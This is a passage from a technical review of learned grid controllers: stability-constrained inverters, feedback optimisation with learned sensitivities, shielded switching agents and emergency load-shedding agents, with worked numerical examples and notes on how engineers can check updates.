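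Yuan and colleagues let inverters use their neighbours' voltages as well as their own. They include limits on reactive power and require the responses to be monotone only collectively, which allows more policies than a separate condition on each inverter. Their curves specify an amount of reactive power for each voltage instead of a rate of change, so the resting voltage v* depends on what the inverters have learned. Suppose the voltage at one bus would be 1.06 p.u. without control, X is 0.1 and the inverter absorbs k(v − 1). With k = 5, the voltage settles at 1.04. If an update reduces k to 2, it settles at 1.05. Both versions are stable, but V measures distance from a different point after the update, so the common Lyapunov function does not establish stability across the change.

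### What the proof assumes

The equation v = Xq + c leaves out line losses, which make the real relationship nonlinear. Feng and colleagues tested on nonlinear models and still corrected every case. Yuan and colleagues note that stability in the linear model implies stability in the nonlinear one only near the resting point, and they do not establish how large that region is. *NEO-Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2025) replaces the linear equation with a neural network trained to predict voltages, and reports better voltage control on a 33-bus test network. But without a single matrix X, the cancellation in the stability proof no longer works.

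The proof also assumes that voltage responds to reactive power in the expected direction. On a heavily loaded grid close to voltage collapse, this response can reverse, and a monotone curve would then push the voltage further from its target. Retraining would not help, because every admissible curve pushes in the same direction.

Delays lower the maximum stable gain. If an inverter acts on a measurement that is one step old, the limit in the single-bus example falls from 20 to 10, so a gain of 15 that was stable without the delay becomes unstable. As with the invented plant of Rohrs and colleagues, a small lag missing from the model is enough to invalidate the theorem's stability guarantee.

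Shi and colleagues also assume that inverters can supply as much reactive power as the curve demands. Suppose the voltage is 1.08 p.u. and has to fall to 1.05. With X = 0.1, the inverter must absorb 0.3 units of reactive power. If it can absorb only 0.2, the voltage falls only to 1.06. V still cannot rise, since an inverter at its limit contributes nothing to the sum, but V stops falling before the voltage reaches 1.05. Spanish operators had a similar problem in April 2025, when generators delivered less reactive power than requested.

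Feng and colleagues guarantee the voltage only at buses with a controller, so a customer between two well-regulated inverters has no such guarantee. V also contains X, so it changes whenever someone reconfigures the network. The proof covers any sequence of controller updates on one network, but rapid switching between networks could reintroduce Branicky's problem.

These gaps explain why Su and colleagues warn that constraints satisfied in theory may still fail in deployment, even though they count Lyapunov methods among those that can enforce strict limits. Engineers can test most of the assumptions by measuring delays and recording how voltage responds to a small change in reactive power. They would need to repeat these tests when the grid changes, but not after every controller update.

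### Does a guarantee make understanding unnecessary?

There is a good case that operators don't need to know what an inverter has learned if a proof covers everything it can learn. Inverters act too fast for anyone to supervise, and operators need a stable controller more than an explanation of an unstable one. Understanding each version also would not have revealed the instability in Branicky's example, where both systems are simple and only a calculation shows what happens when they alternate. Similarly, understanding each of ten inverters that are stable separately would not reveal that they are unstable together. According to UC San Diego's *Stability-constrained Learning*, a research group's project page, operators would rather keep proven linear controllers than use learned ones without guarantees. The page cites no survey of operators, but the preference is plausible.

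This argument succeeds for stability, and nobody should have to judge by eye whether a learned curve will make the voltage oscillate. But the proof shows only that voltages return to range, and an update can change several other things that matter to operators and customers.

A stability guarantee does not limit cost, including the time that customers spend with voltage out of range. With X = 0.1, a gain of 0.1 removes 1 percent of the error per step and takes 69 steps to halve it. A gain of 5 halves the error in one step, yet the two controllers are equally stable. Feng and colleagues note that their main theorem sets no limit on recovery time, but they show how to add one. For example, reducing V by at least 75 percent per step requires a gain between 5 and 15 in this case. Adding such a limit would answer this objection to stability guarantees, but someone must first decide how fast recovery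 needs to be.

Fairness between customers is harder to settle in this way. Suppose two households have inverters at almost the same point, each with a gain of 2.5, and together they halve the voltage error at every step. If learning changes the gains to 4.5 and 0.5, the voltage behaves as before, but one household now supplies 90 percent of the reactive power. Reactive power takes up inverter capacity. An inverter rated at 5 kVA that absorbs 3 kilovars can deliver at most 4 kilowatts, so on a sunny day its owner may lose a fifth of the output. Engineers could add a rule that caps each household's share, but someone would first have to notice the shift and decide what share is fair.

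The inverters can also counteract operators' actions. In the proof, an operator's action is just another change in the constant c. Suppose an operator adjusts a transformer to raise the voltage by 0.02 p.u. at a bus that is already at its upper limit. With X = 0.1, the inverter absorbs 0.2 units of reactive power and cancels the change. The system remains stable, but the operator sees no lasting effect and the inverter has less capacity left for the next disturbance. The same adjustment might have worked the day before, if an update has since narrowed the range in which the inverter does nothing. An operator who does not know about the update could easily misread the result.

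The relevant information is easy to provide for these controllers because each policy is a curve with one input, which engineers can plot before and after an update. Shi and colleagues plotted the linear, unconstrained and monotone policies side by side for their five inverters. Comparing two versions would show whether the inactive range had moved, which inverters had become more aggressive and by how much. On a network with thousands of inverters, a program could rank them by the size of the change and show people only the largest. Operators would still need a simulation to see the combined effect, as the blackout in Spain and Portugal showed, but they could run it with the actual curves.

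Requiring readable controllers would therefore reduce performance little here. It would reduce performance more for controllers like those of Yuan and colleagues, which respond to several voltages at once and cannot be drawn as single curves. Whether the extra performance is worth the lost readability would depend on the size of the gain on the particular network and on whether operators would use the plots.

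## A Swiss grid controller and the learning of a few physical numbers

The monotone inverters learn their control rule. A controller can instead keep its rule fixed and learn only a few numbers that describe the grid, such as how far a voltage rises when an inverter supplies more reactive power. Engineers can calculate or measure these numbers themselves and compare each update with their own values. A controller of this kind went into service in Switzerland in December 2022, although its numbers stayed fixed. Researchers at the same university, ETH Zurich, had already simulated a version that learns them.

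### The installation at AEW

Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization*, describe how they connected the controller to AEW Energie's local grid, which supplies 100,000 people. The controller adjusts 16 solar inverters at one site, about 9 km from the point where AEW's network joins the regional grid. Together, the inverters can supply or absorb up to 480 kilovars. Once a minute, the controller receives the voltage at three points and the reactive power flow at the connection to the regional grid, then sends the inverters new power factors.

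The main purpose was financial. Every 15 minutes, the national transmission company, Swissgrid, sets a target voltage for each bus on its network. It pays companies whose reactive power moves the voltage towards the target and charges those whose reactive power moves it away. The regional grid company passes a similar tariff on to AEW. The controller also has to keep voltages on the local line within limits.

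### One step of the controller

The method, online feedback optimisation, repeats a short cycle: measure the grid, make a small move towards lower cost, and measure again. If q is the inverters' reactive power and f(q) the cost, the move without any limits would be q ← q − α∇f(q), where ∇f is the slope of the cost and α the step size. To respect the limits, the controller instead finds the move w closest to −∇f that satisfies

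q_min ≤ q + αw ≤ q_max and v_min ≤ v + αHw ≤ v_max,

and changes q by αw. Here v is the measured voltage and H is the sensitivity matrix. Like X in the monotone inverters' stability proof, H gives the effect of each inverter's reactive power on each voltage. It is the only model of the grid that the method needs.

Suppose the estimated sensitivity H is a single number, 0.04 p.u. per megavar, the voltage is 1.04 p.u. and the upper limit is 1.05. The tariff favours supplying another 0.4 megavars, but that would raise the voltage to a predicted 1.056, so the controller supplies only 0.25. If the true sensitivity is 0.03, the voltage rises to 1.0475 instead of 1.05. The controller finds the remaining margin at the next measurement and supplies another 0.0625 megavars.

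This tolerance of errors is the method's main advantage over calculating set-points from a full grid model. In *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids*, Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues (2019) found that model-based dispatch on a real distribution grid needed an accurate model and measurements of every load to regulate voltage properly. Feedback optimisation kept voltage within the limits without load measurements.

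The method assumes that the grid settles between moves, as *Stability and Performance of Online Feedback Optimization for Distribution Grid Flexibility* (2025) states.

### The first months in service

Ortmann and colleagues designed the AEW controller to run around the clock and analysed its first months. When the tariff changed at noon, the controller moved the inverters to the new optimum over several steps. The paper does not say how much money AEW gained. No voltage left its limits, so the pilot did not test voltage control. A study that Ortmann and colleagues cite calculated that such control could let a grid carry 9 percent more active power before voltages reached their limits, but the pilot did not provide evidence on this.

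The existing equipment caused problems. The inverters accepted only nine power factors, from 0.8 inductive (absorbing reactive power) to 0.8 capacitive (supplying it). The first step away from 1, to 0.95, already used 44 percent of the reactive power available at a given output. At low output, the inverters supplied reactive power even when the controller told them to absorb it, because older technical rules required them to follow such commands only above 5 percent of rated power.

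The inverters also took about four minutes to respond to a new set-point, but the German connection standard that the researchers cite allows a voltage violation to last only one minute. The controller calculates a new correction every minute, so it could send the same correction four times before the first took effect. Ortmann and colleagues recommend a cycle of less than ten seconds. This would solve the problem if the delay is always about four cycles and so shrinks with the cycle length, but not if the delay comes from the inverters themselves.

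If a loss of communication stops measurements for five minutes, the controller sets every power factor to 1, which means no reactive power. The inverters do the same if commands stop. Staff can also switch the controller off or choose the set-points by hand from a dashboard.

### Learning the sensitivities in simulation

At AEW, the engineers calculated H from a model and kept it constant, but the true sensitivities change with demand, generation and switch positions. *Adaptive Real-Time Grid Operation via Online Feedback Optimization with Sensitivity Estimation* (Picallo, Ortmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that revises its estimate of the sensitivities at every step. The controller compares each change in voltage with the change predicted from its current estimate, then adjusts the estimate by recursive least squares, as the self-tuning stabilisers do. Weak noise added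 to the set-points keeps the data informative.

The simulation covered one hour on a standard 123-bus network in one-second steps, using real household demand. The controller had 25 inputs: the active and reactive power of two solar and two wind plants on three phases, and the voltage at the substation. Its set-points stayed far from the optimum when it used a constant sensitivity, but came close when it learned the sensitivities. Learning also reduced the number of voltage violations nearly to the level achieved with the exact sensitivities.

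Picallo and colleagues then introduced errors of up to 20 percent in the electrical data for some lines. At the same step size, the controller with fixed sensitivities became unstable, while the one that kept learning them still followed the optimum. A smaller step size made the fixed controller stable again, but it then followed the optimum poorly.

Picallo and colleagues also prove that the average estimate approaches the true sensitivity and that the expected squared error stays bounded. The proof doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is close, or even has the right sign. It assumes that the sensitivities drift at random in small steps. The researchers left sudden line failures, communication delays and missing data for later work.

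### An estimate with the wrong sign

Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.04 p.u. per megavar, and an inverter supplies another 0.1 megavars just as a nearby factory starts its motors. The inverter raises the voltage by 0.004 p.u. and the factory lowers it by 0.005, so the voltage falls by 0.001. An estimator that attributes the whole change to the inverter calculates a sensitivity of −0.001/0.1 = −0.01 p.u. per megavar.

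Later the voltage reaches 1.06 p.u., above the limit of 1.05. The right correction is to absorb 0.25 megavars. With an estimate of −0.01, the controller calculates that supplying 1 megavar will lower the voltage by 0.01. Instead, the voltage rises by 0.04, to 1.10. The excess has grown fivefold, and it would grow fivefold again at every step until the inverter reached its limit. The estimator could learn from the unexpected rise, but only after customers had received the higher voltage.

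A check against the network model can catch the error before the controller uses the estimate. On a line without branches, the sensitivity is roughly the reactance between the substation and the inverter divided by the square of the voltage. (Reactance is the part of a line's opposition to alternating current that comes from its magnetic field.) A reactance of 10.24 ohms at 16 kV gives 10.24/16² = 0.04 p.u. per megavar. *Online Feedback Optimization of Energy Storage to Smooth Data Center Grid Impacts* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation for three-phase networks, starting from the resistance and reactance of each line.

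The reactance is positive, so a sensitivity estimate of −0.01 has the wrong sign. Engineers can also calculate a range for the sensitivity. If uncertain line data and different switch positions put the reactance between 7.7 and 12.8 ohms, the sensitivity should lie between 0.03 and 0.05. A program can reject any estimate outside this range, keep the last accepted value and alert an engineer.

The range matters because an estimate with the right sign can still be dangerous. If Ĥ is the estimate of H, each correction changes an excess voltage by a factor of

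1 − H/Ĥ.

With H = 0.04 and Ĥ = 0.015, the factor is −1.67, so the voltage overshoots by more at each step. If H and Ĥ both lie between 0.03 and 0.05, the factor stays between −0.67 and 0.4, and the excess shrinks by at least a third per step, even if the estimate changes every second. This one calculation therefore covers every update that the check accepts.

That calculation assumes that the inverter responds before the next measurement. With a delay of four steps, as at AEW, H/Ĥ would have to stay below about 0.35, so the controller would need to make smaller corrections at each step even with a perfect estimate. The range also depends on the algorithm. The controller of Picallo and colleagues multiplies its voltage correction by the estimate instead of dividing by it, so it risks overshooting when the estimate is too large. With several inverters, a program has to check the matrix as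 a whole, because individually harmless errors can add up.

The check can also reject a correct estimate. If someone reroutes the line and its reactance rises to 18 ohms, the true sensitivity becomes 0.07, outside the accepted range. An alert therefore means only that the estimate and the model disagree, and an engineer has to find out which is wrong.

### A converter that learns its gains

Feedback optimisation works with settled voltages, so it cannot damp oscillations that develop within a second. The converter of a battery or wind turbine may start to oscillate when the surrounding grid becomes weaker. Zhao, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Adaptive Control of Grid-Connected Power Converters via Output-Feedback Data-Enabled Policy Optimization*, damp such oscillations by learning a matrix of gains directly from measurements. The controller adds two signals to the converter's current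 targets:

u = Kz + e,

where z is a condensed record of recent inputs and outputs, K holds the gains and e is weak probing noise. The cost combines the squared deviations with the control effort. At each time step, the program uses the accumulated data to calculate how the cost depends on K, and moves K a short way in the improving direction.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in detailed simulations, not on hardware. In the first test, a converter began to oscillate when they cut the short-circuit ratio, a measure of the grid's strength relative to the converter, from 5 to 2.21. They injected noise for 1.5 seconds to collect data, calculated initial gains and switched the controller on, and the oscillation died away. A similar procedure worked for a wind generator after three seconds of data collection.

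They then reduced some of the wind generator's voltage-control parameters by 10 percent and introduced a disturbance 12 seconds later. The controller that had kept learning damped the resulting swing quickly, while one with the initial gains performed worse. This shows the value of updating those gains, but not that learning beats a fixed controller designed from the start for a range of conditions, although Zhao and colleagues argue that such designs tend to be too cautious.

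The method is also fast. Each update took about 1 millisecond on a laptop processor, compared with 15 for an earlier method that solves an optimisation problem at every step. At 200 steps a second, each update must finish within 5 milliseconds.

Published accounts of the stability guarantee differ. The converter paper states that the underlying method is provably stable for linear systems that do not change. About six months later, Zhao, Chiuso and Dörfler (2025), in *Policy Gradient Adaptive Control for the LQR*, wrote that the method's closed-loop stability "remains unclear", and gave a proof for a wider family of methods that includes it. The proof requires a linear system, initial gains that already stabilise it, inputs that vary enough and a sufficiently small step size. Under these conditions, the effect of the starting state dies away and the remaining deviations stay within a bound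 set by the noise. The conditions do not cover sudden changes in the grid, which are the reason for learning in the converter tests.

Later variants address other weaknesses. *A Modified Adaptive Data-Enabled Policy Optimization Control to Resolve State Perturbations*, by Kaheni, Persson and colleagues, changes the algorithm so that it disturbs the system less. *A Data-Enabled Primal-Dual Approach for Policy Learning* (2026) adds explicit constraints and tests them in numerical examples, including one on safe exploration.

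### What a reviewer can check

The wind generator's controller has only 24 gains, but an engineer would struggle to judge them one by one. Each gain multiplies a mixture of recent measurements, and the program derives the mixtures from the data. The sign of each mixture is arbitrary, because reversing it along with the signs of its gains leaves the controller unchanged. A gain of 3 in one installation may therefore mean the same as −3 in another. Engineers can't use a network model to determine what an individual gain should be. They have to test the whole matrix of gains in a simulation, and the program updated that matrix 2,400 times in the 12 seconds before the disturbance.

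A sensitivity has a unit, an expected sign and a value that engineers can confirm by changing the reactive power and watching the voltage. This makes updates much easier to review. In the 123-bus simulation, the matrix had thousands of entries, too many to read every second, but a program can check them all and show engineers only those that failed or changed most. The check can use a rough network model, because the model only has to supply a range.

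To predict what the controller will do, a reviewer needs the cost function, the limits and the step size as well as the sensitivities. At AEW, the set-points moved at noon because the tariff changed, although H stayed the same.

If the AEW controller had learned how voltage responds to its commands, it might have found almost no response on dull days, when the inverters ignored those commands. A check based on line reactance would have rejected this finding even though it was correct. Learning from measured reactive power instead of commands would avoid this problem, and comparing the measurements with the commands would reveal the inverters' fault.

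For slow voltage control, the restriction seems to reduce performance only slightly, since the learned sensitivities brought the simulated controller close to the calculated optimum. But it prevents the controller from learning to anticipate changes such as the evening rise in demand. Neither research group compared its method with a less restricted one on the same task, so how much performance is lost is unknown.

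The restriction is a greater drawback for controlling fast oscillations. Engineers could let a converter estimate only the short-circuit ratio and choose from sets of gains tested in advance. They could check the ratio against the network model, but the converter would adapt only to changes that affect the ratio. In the wind generator test, the change was in the generator's own control parameters, so the ratio would have stayed the same and the converter would have kept its old gains.

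## Grid-switching agents behind a shield that checks each action

Engineers keep the monotone inverters and the sensitivity-learning controller safe by limiting what they can learn. A shield instead lets the policy change in any way and checks each action before it reaches the grid. This is attractive for controllers that relieve overloaded lines by switching equipment, because each switching action changes the network and the stability proof for inverters holds only for a fixed network.

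### Rerouting power at substations

A substation joins lines, generators and customers through metal bars called busbars. Operators can disconnect a line or split a substation by moving some of its connections to a second busbar. Both actions, which engineers call topology control, change the routes power takes.

Suppose two generators, each producing 75 MW, feed a substation from which two lines run to a city. Line A has half the reactance of line B, so it carries 100 MW and line B carries 50 MW. Each line has a limit of 90 MW, so line A's loading (flow divided by limit) is 1.11. Operators can connect one generator and line A to one busbar, and the other generator and line B to a second. Each line then carries 75 MW, a loading of 0.83, without either generator changing its output. But if line A later trips, the generator on its busbar can no longer supply the city.

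Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that switching costs almost nothing, while changing generators' output is expensive. Grid companies still make little use of switching, partly because the number of combinations makes the problem hard for optimisation programs to solve. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, count 55 possible actions at one substation with seven connections, and more than 65,000 at a single substation on larger test grids.

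RTE, the French transmission company, built an open-source simulator called Grid2Op for this task and organised public contests that use it. Time advances in five-minute steps, and by default an agent can switch one line and rearrange one substation per step. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically. The simulation ends if any customer or generator loses its connection. Grid2Op handles voltage control and the balance of supply and demand itself, so agents' scores mainly reflect how well they manage line loading.

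### A policy that proposes and a shield that blocks

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Gitesh Malik places a fixed check between a learned policy and a simulated grid. At each step, the policy proposes an action. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead and allows the action only if

max ρ ≤ ρ_max,

where max ρ is the highest predicted loading on any line. Otherwise it blocks the action and substitutes another.

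The paper gives ρ_max as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. It describes the substitute both as the nearest safe action and as doing nothing. It still contains an instruction to replace its figures, so its results deserve more caution than those of a finished paper. If the appendix is right that the agents could only do nothing or disconnect one line, the tests did not cover splitting substations.

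Malik trained the agents on a 14-substation grid and did not let them learn during the tests. One policy chose switching actions directly, while a two-level policy chose a topology goal for a lower layer to carry out. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours:

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | Direct policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | not reported |
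| Normal conditions | Direct policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Normal conditions | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | not reported |
| Forced line outages | Direct policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Forced line outages | Direct policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Forced line outages | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Unseen grid | Two-level policy with shield | 190.2 | 0.84 | 0.1 |
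| Large unseen grid | Direct policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large unseen grid | Shield without the two-level policy | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large unseen grid | Two-level policy | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large unseen grid | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The outage tests provide the best evidence for the shield, which tripled the survival time of the direct policy. However, the two-level policy needed the shield only once in four runs, so the policy itself probably accounts for most of its success. Malik did not report how the two-level policy performed in these tests without the shield. A perfect record over 20 runs is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

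All the controllers survived every step on the large unseen grid, so the test was too easy to distinguish between them. Even the direct policy without a shield had almost the same peak loading as the full design. The result shows that the full design can run on an unfamiliar grid, but not that the shield made this possible.

A comparison with a simple search would have been more informative. Van der Sar and colleagues report that most contest entries used the simulator to try out actions. The team that placed second in 2021 used no learning for its switching decisions. When the grid was in danger, its program simulated 208 actions and took the one with the lowest peak loading. A shield needs the same simulator, so a grid company would want to know how much a learned policy adds to such a search before taking on the extra work of assuring the policy.

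### The trusted controller behind the untrusted one

The idea goes back at least to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. In a Simplex system, engineers design a simple fallback controller and calculate the region of states from which it can always recover. A more complex controller operates without intervention well inside that region, and the fallback controller takes over when the system gets too close to the edge. Sha also helped develop a newer design, AutoSafe, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares with Simplex.

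Cao and colleagues measure the distance to the edge as

Δ = 1 − sᵀPs,

where s lists the deviations from the target and the matrix P comes from a Lyapunov function for the fallback controller. Δ is 1 at the target and 0 at the edge. The switch happens at a positive value of Δ, while recovery is still possible.

A grid can be within its limits when it is already too late for the fallback controller to prevent an overload. Suppose a line's loading is rising by 0.02 per step, and the fallback controller can only reduce a generator's output, which takes two steps to work. If the controller takes over at 0.96, the loading peaks at the limit of 1.00. If it takes over at 0.99, the loading reaches 1.03. A shield that looks one step ahead would still approve an action leading to 0.99, because 0.99 is within the limit.

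Engineers can use a recovery region to prove safety without assuming anything about the policy. Let this region, R, be a set of states within limits from which the fallback controller keeps the grid in R under every disturbance in a set D. The shield allows an action only if the next state would be in R under every disturbance in D, and otherwise uses the fallback controller. A grid that starts in R is therefore still in R after one step, and so after every later step.

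This argument does not depend on the policy's parameters θ. In the verification problem, the permitted set T contains every possible policy, so the proof still holds after a policy update. Engineers have to renew the proof when they change the shield, the fallback controller or the grid. They also have to make sure that the learning program cannot alter the shield.

Malik's shield is also independent of the policy, but its guarantee is weaker because it checks line limits one step ahead instead of membership in R. Its fallback, given in the appendix, is to do nothing. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show that doing nothing can be a poor choice. They raised demand on a 14-substation grid by 25 percent and let a simulated opponent disconnect lines at every step. With no agent acting, the grid survived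 an average of 70 out of 100 steps after one initial line failure, 37 after two and less than one after five. With their trained agent, it survived at least 95 steps on average in each case, so useful actions were usually available. The test was deliberately harsh, but a shield is also most likely to intervene when a grid has just lost several lines.

### What a one-step check can miss

The shield in Malik's tests used the simulator's own model of the grid, so the tests give little evidence of how it would perform with an inaccurate model. If predictions of a line's loading on a real grid had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, an action with a predicted loading of 0.98 would have a 16 percent chance of overloading the line. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 would require a threshold of about 0.94, which would also block many harmless actions. A margin helps only with errors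 of a known size, so it would not have helped in South Australia, where the model left out a limit.

A short look-ahead misses problems that build up. Under normal conditions, random actions behind the shield kept the grid operating for only about half of each run. If disconnections were the only actions available, each one probably looked harmless for the next five minutes, but together they left too few lines. Malik acknowledges that overloads can develop later and suggests simulating several steps. Simulating more steps takes more computing time and depends on forecasts, which become less accurate further ahead.

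The check also assumes that no other line fails. In the two-generator example, splitting the substation passes because both lines are below their limits, yet the next line failure would cut off a generator. Repeating the calculation with each line removed in turn would catch this, as it would for the power-flow check that followed the Jiangsu project. On the large test grid, however, this would take 59 extra simulations for every proposed action.

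Sometimes no safe action remains. Malik describes the limits as hard invariants, but after the forced outages the direct policy had an average peak loading of 1.14 even with the shield. Blocking an action cannot remove an overload that already exists. The shield then needs a rule for choosing the least harmful action, and operators need to know that no safe action is left. RTE's 2021 contest rewarded agents for raising an alarm in time. Agents earned extra points for identifying the right part of the grid, and the contest limited how often they could raise an alarm. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the winning agent raised an alarm when it could not resolve an overload. The third-placed agent searched several steps ahead, which helped it recognise critical situations earlier.

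### What the rate of interventions reveals

A shield can hide a bad update, because line loadings may look the same as before if the new policy proposes more unsafe actions and the shield blocks them. Malik's results contain a possible example. The two-level policy with the shield had 0.25 blocked actions per run on the 14-substation grid and between 10 and 12 on the large unseen grid. The policy survived every step on both grids, so survival alone would not have revealed the difference.

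The extra interventions matter because no shield is perfect. Suppose one in 1,000 unsafe proposals gets past it. A policy that makes six unsafe proposals a day then causes a violation about every 167 days. If an update to the policy raises this to 60 a day, the same shield lets a violation through about every 17 days.

Engineers can monitor for this by counting the shield's interventions. If they occur independently at an average rate of six a day, the number N in one day follows a Poisson distribution, and

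P(N ≥ 15) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁶6ᵏ/k! ≈ 0.0014,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 14. An alarm at 15 would therefore go off by chance about once in two years. It would also miss many bad updates. If the true rate doubled to 12, the alarm would go off on only 23 percent of days. Counting over three days, with a threshold of 33, detects a doubling about 71 percent of the time with a similar chance of a false alarm per test. But three days is most of the life of a version that developers replace twice a week.

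Storms violate the assumption that interventions are independent. Suppose nine days in ten are calm, with an average of four interventions, and one in ten is stormy, with an average of 24. The overall average is still six, but almost every stormy day triggers the 15-intervention alarm, so false alarms occur about every ten days instead of every two years. If an update doubled the calm-day average to eight, the alarm would go off on fewer than 2 percent of calm days. A single overload can also produce a blocked action every five minutes until it clears, so 12 interventions in an hour may all have one cause.

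Comparing versions on the same weather is better. Engineers can run the old policy in shadow operation, send both versions' proposals to the shield, and count the separate incidents in which it would block only one of them. If the versions are equally good, each should be the one blocked in about half of these incidents. The probability that the new version would be the one blocked in at least 20 of 25 is then about 0.002, assuming the incidents are independent.

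An intervention record is also easy to read. An entry such as "blocked: would load line 12 to 107 percent" gives an operator the reason for the block without explaining the neural network. However, the record covers only dangers the shield can detect. A falling intervention rate may mean that the policy has improved, now does nothing most of the time, or has moved towards unsafe actions the shield mistakenly allows. Engineers can distinguish these cases by tracking how often the policy acts and how far the shield's predictions differ from later measurements.

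### Blending the policy with a safe controller

A shield can interfere with learning when it replaces several different unsafe proposals with the same fallback action. The learning program then receives the same result for each proposal, with no information about which was closest to being acceptable. Cao and colleagues tested this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The fallback controller steered the cart towards one position, while the policy's task was to reach another. When the positions were 0.1 or 0.2 metres apart, the intervention rate fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. A persistently high rate may therefore mean that the policy and the fallback controller have conflicting goals, even if no update has made the policy worse.

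AutoSafe avoids the abrupt switch by mixing the two actions:

a = (1 − λ)·a_policy + λ·a_safe.

The weight λ depends on the remaining safety margin m, which runs from 1 in a clearly safe state to 0 at the boundary:

λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

Learning also adjusts p, which determines how early the safe controller has an effect. At m = 0.5, the safe controller's share is 38 percent if p = 1 but less than 1 percent if p = 10. At the boundary, λ is 1 whatever the value of p, so the safe controller has full control. An update can therefore delay the safe controller's influence but not remove it.

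AutoSafe had no safety violations in four simulated tasks: balancing a pole, regulating blood glucose, flying a quadrotor and steering a four-legged robot. In the quadrotor task, a Simplex controller that switched abruptly averaged 50 violations and scored 17.5, compared with 740.8 for AutoSafe. The researchers also ran AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole while a remote computer sent new parameters. This test is closer to online learning in service than Malik's tests of frozen policies.

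Cao and colleagues did not test AutoSafe on a power grid. It requires actions that can vary continuously, such as reactive power set-points, so it does not suit actions such as disconnecting a line, which cannot be partly carried out. It also needs a safe controller and a safety margin derived from a model of the system, so errors in that model would limit it as they limit a shield.

### Limiting how far one update can go

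Engineers can also restrict the learning step. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a method that calculates two directions in parameter space, one that increases the reward and one that reduces the predicted risk of future violations. When the directions conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other, then combines what remains.

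Suppose there are two parameters, the reward direction is (2, 0), and the risk-reducing direction is (−1, 1). Adding them gives (1, 1), which is at right angles to the risk-reducing direction, so a small step along it increases the reward without reducing the risk. Removing from each direction the part that opposes the other leaves (1, 1) and (0, 1). A small step along any mixture that includes some of both, such as their sum (1, 2), increases the reward and reduces the risk.

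This holds only for sufficiently small steps, because both directions change as the parameters move. Hao and colleagues prove that the step size η is small enough if

η < min{1/(2L_task), 1/(2L_risk)},

where the two values of L bound how quickly the reward and risk gradients can change. If the larger is 10, η must be below 0.05.

The proof assumes exact gradients and known bounds, but a real learning program has only estimates from limited data. The risk is averaged over starting states, so it can be low even if the policy responds badly to one rare line failure. In a simulated emergency-braking task, the policy stopped safely from all 15 starting states and performed about 1 percent worse than the optimum. In four simulated robot tasks, it violated a safety limit in 0.3 to 4.9 percent of episodes. These rates were mostly lower than those of competing methods, but too high for a grid without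 a separate shield. Hao and colleagues did not test the method on a grid.

A small change in parameters can also greatly change what a switching agent does. If its score for disconnecting a line is 1.99 and its score for doing nothing is 2.00, a tiny update can reverse the choice. Before deploying an update, engineers could run the old and new versions on stored grid snapshots and count how often their choices differ. They could then examine those cases, starting with those where the new version disconnects a line that the old one left in service.

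## Turning an emergency load-shedding agent into readable rules

Counting how often two versions of an agent disagree measures the size of an update, but does not show which changes matter or why they happened. Emergency load-shedding agents, which disconnect customers to stop a voltage collapse, are a demanding test for methods that try to identify and explain the important changes. These agents act faster than anyone can supervise, and a wrong choice either disconnects customers needlessly or lets the voltage collapse.

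### Disconnecting customers in time

Voltage normally recovers as soon as circuit breakers isolate a short circuit. But on a hot day, the drop in voltage can stall many air-conditioner motors, which then draw heavy currents and keep the voltage low for several seconds. Disconnecting some customers lets the rest of the grid recover. Relays at substations already do this in fixed steps when the local voltage falls below a threshold. They react quickly but don't coordinate, so they can disconnect more customers than necessary.

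Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to coordinate load shedding at three substations on a standard 39-bus test grid. Most of them worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent receives 11 readings: eight voltages and the share of customers' demand still connected at each of the three substations. It also keeps the nine previous sets, for a total of 110 inputs. At each substation it either does nothing or disconnects 20 percent of the original demand, so it has 2³ = 8 actions. Its neural network has about 96,000 parameters.

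After the fault ends, voltages must reach 0.80 p.u. within 0.33 seconds, 0.90 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. The reward subtracts points for voltages below these levels and for disconnected demand, with a penalty of 1,000 if any voltage is still below 0.95 p.u. after four seconds.

Training took 21 hours and used faults at three buses. Huang and colleagues then simulated 960 scenarios, combining four levels of demand, two sets of motor characteristics, 30 fault locations and four fault durations. In 462 scenarios, voltage would have recovered too slowly without action. The agent earned a higher reward than the relays in 92 percent of those. Huang and colleagues also compared the agent with model predictive control, which uses a grid model to calculate the best sequence of actions. The agent outperformed predictive control in 57 percent of cases when the grid model was accurate,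 and in 91 percent when two motor characteristics were 10 percent higher than the model assumed. The agent needed 0.13 seconds of computing time on average, compared with 23.7 seconds for predictive control.

These percentages compare scores on the reward the agent was trained to maximise. They don't show how many scenarios met the voltage standard. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the agent is fast enough for operators to verify its actions when necessary. That is hard to believe, because the agent makes 15 decisions before the last voltage deadline.

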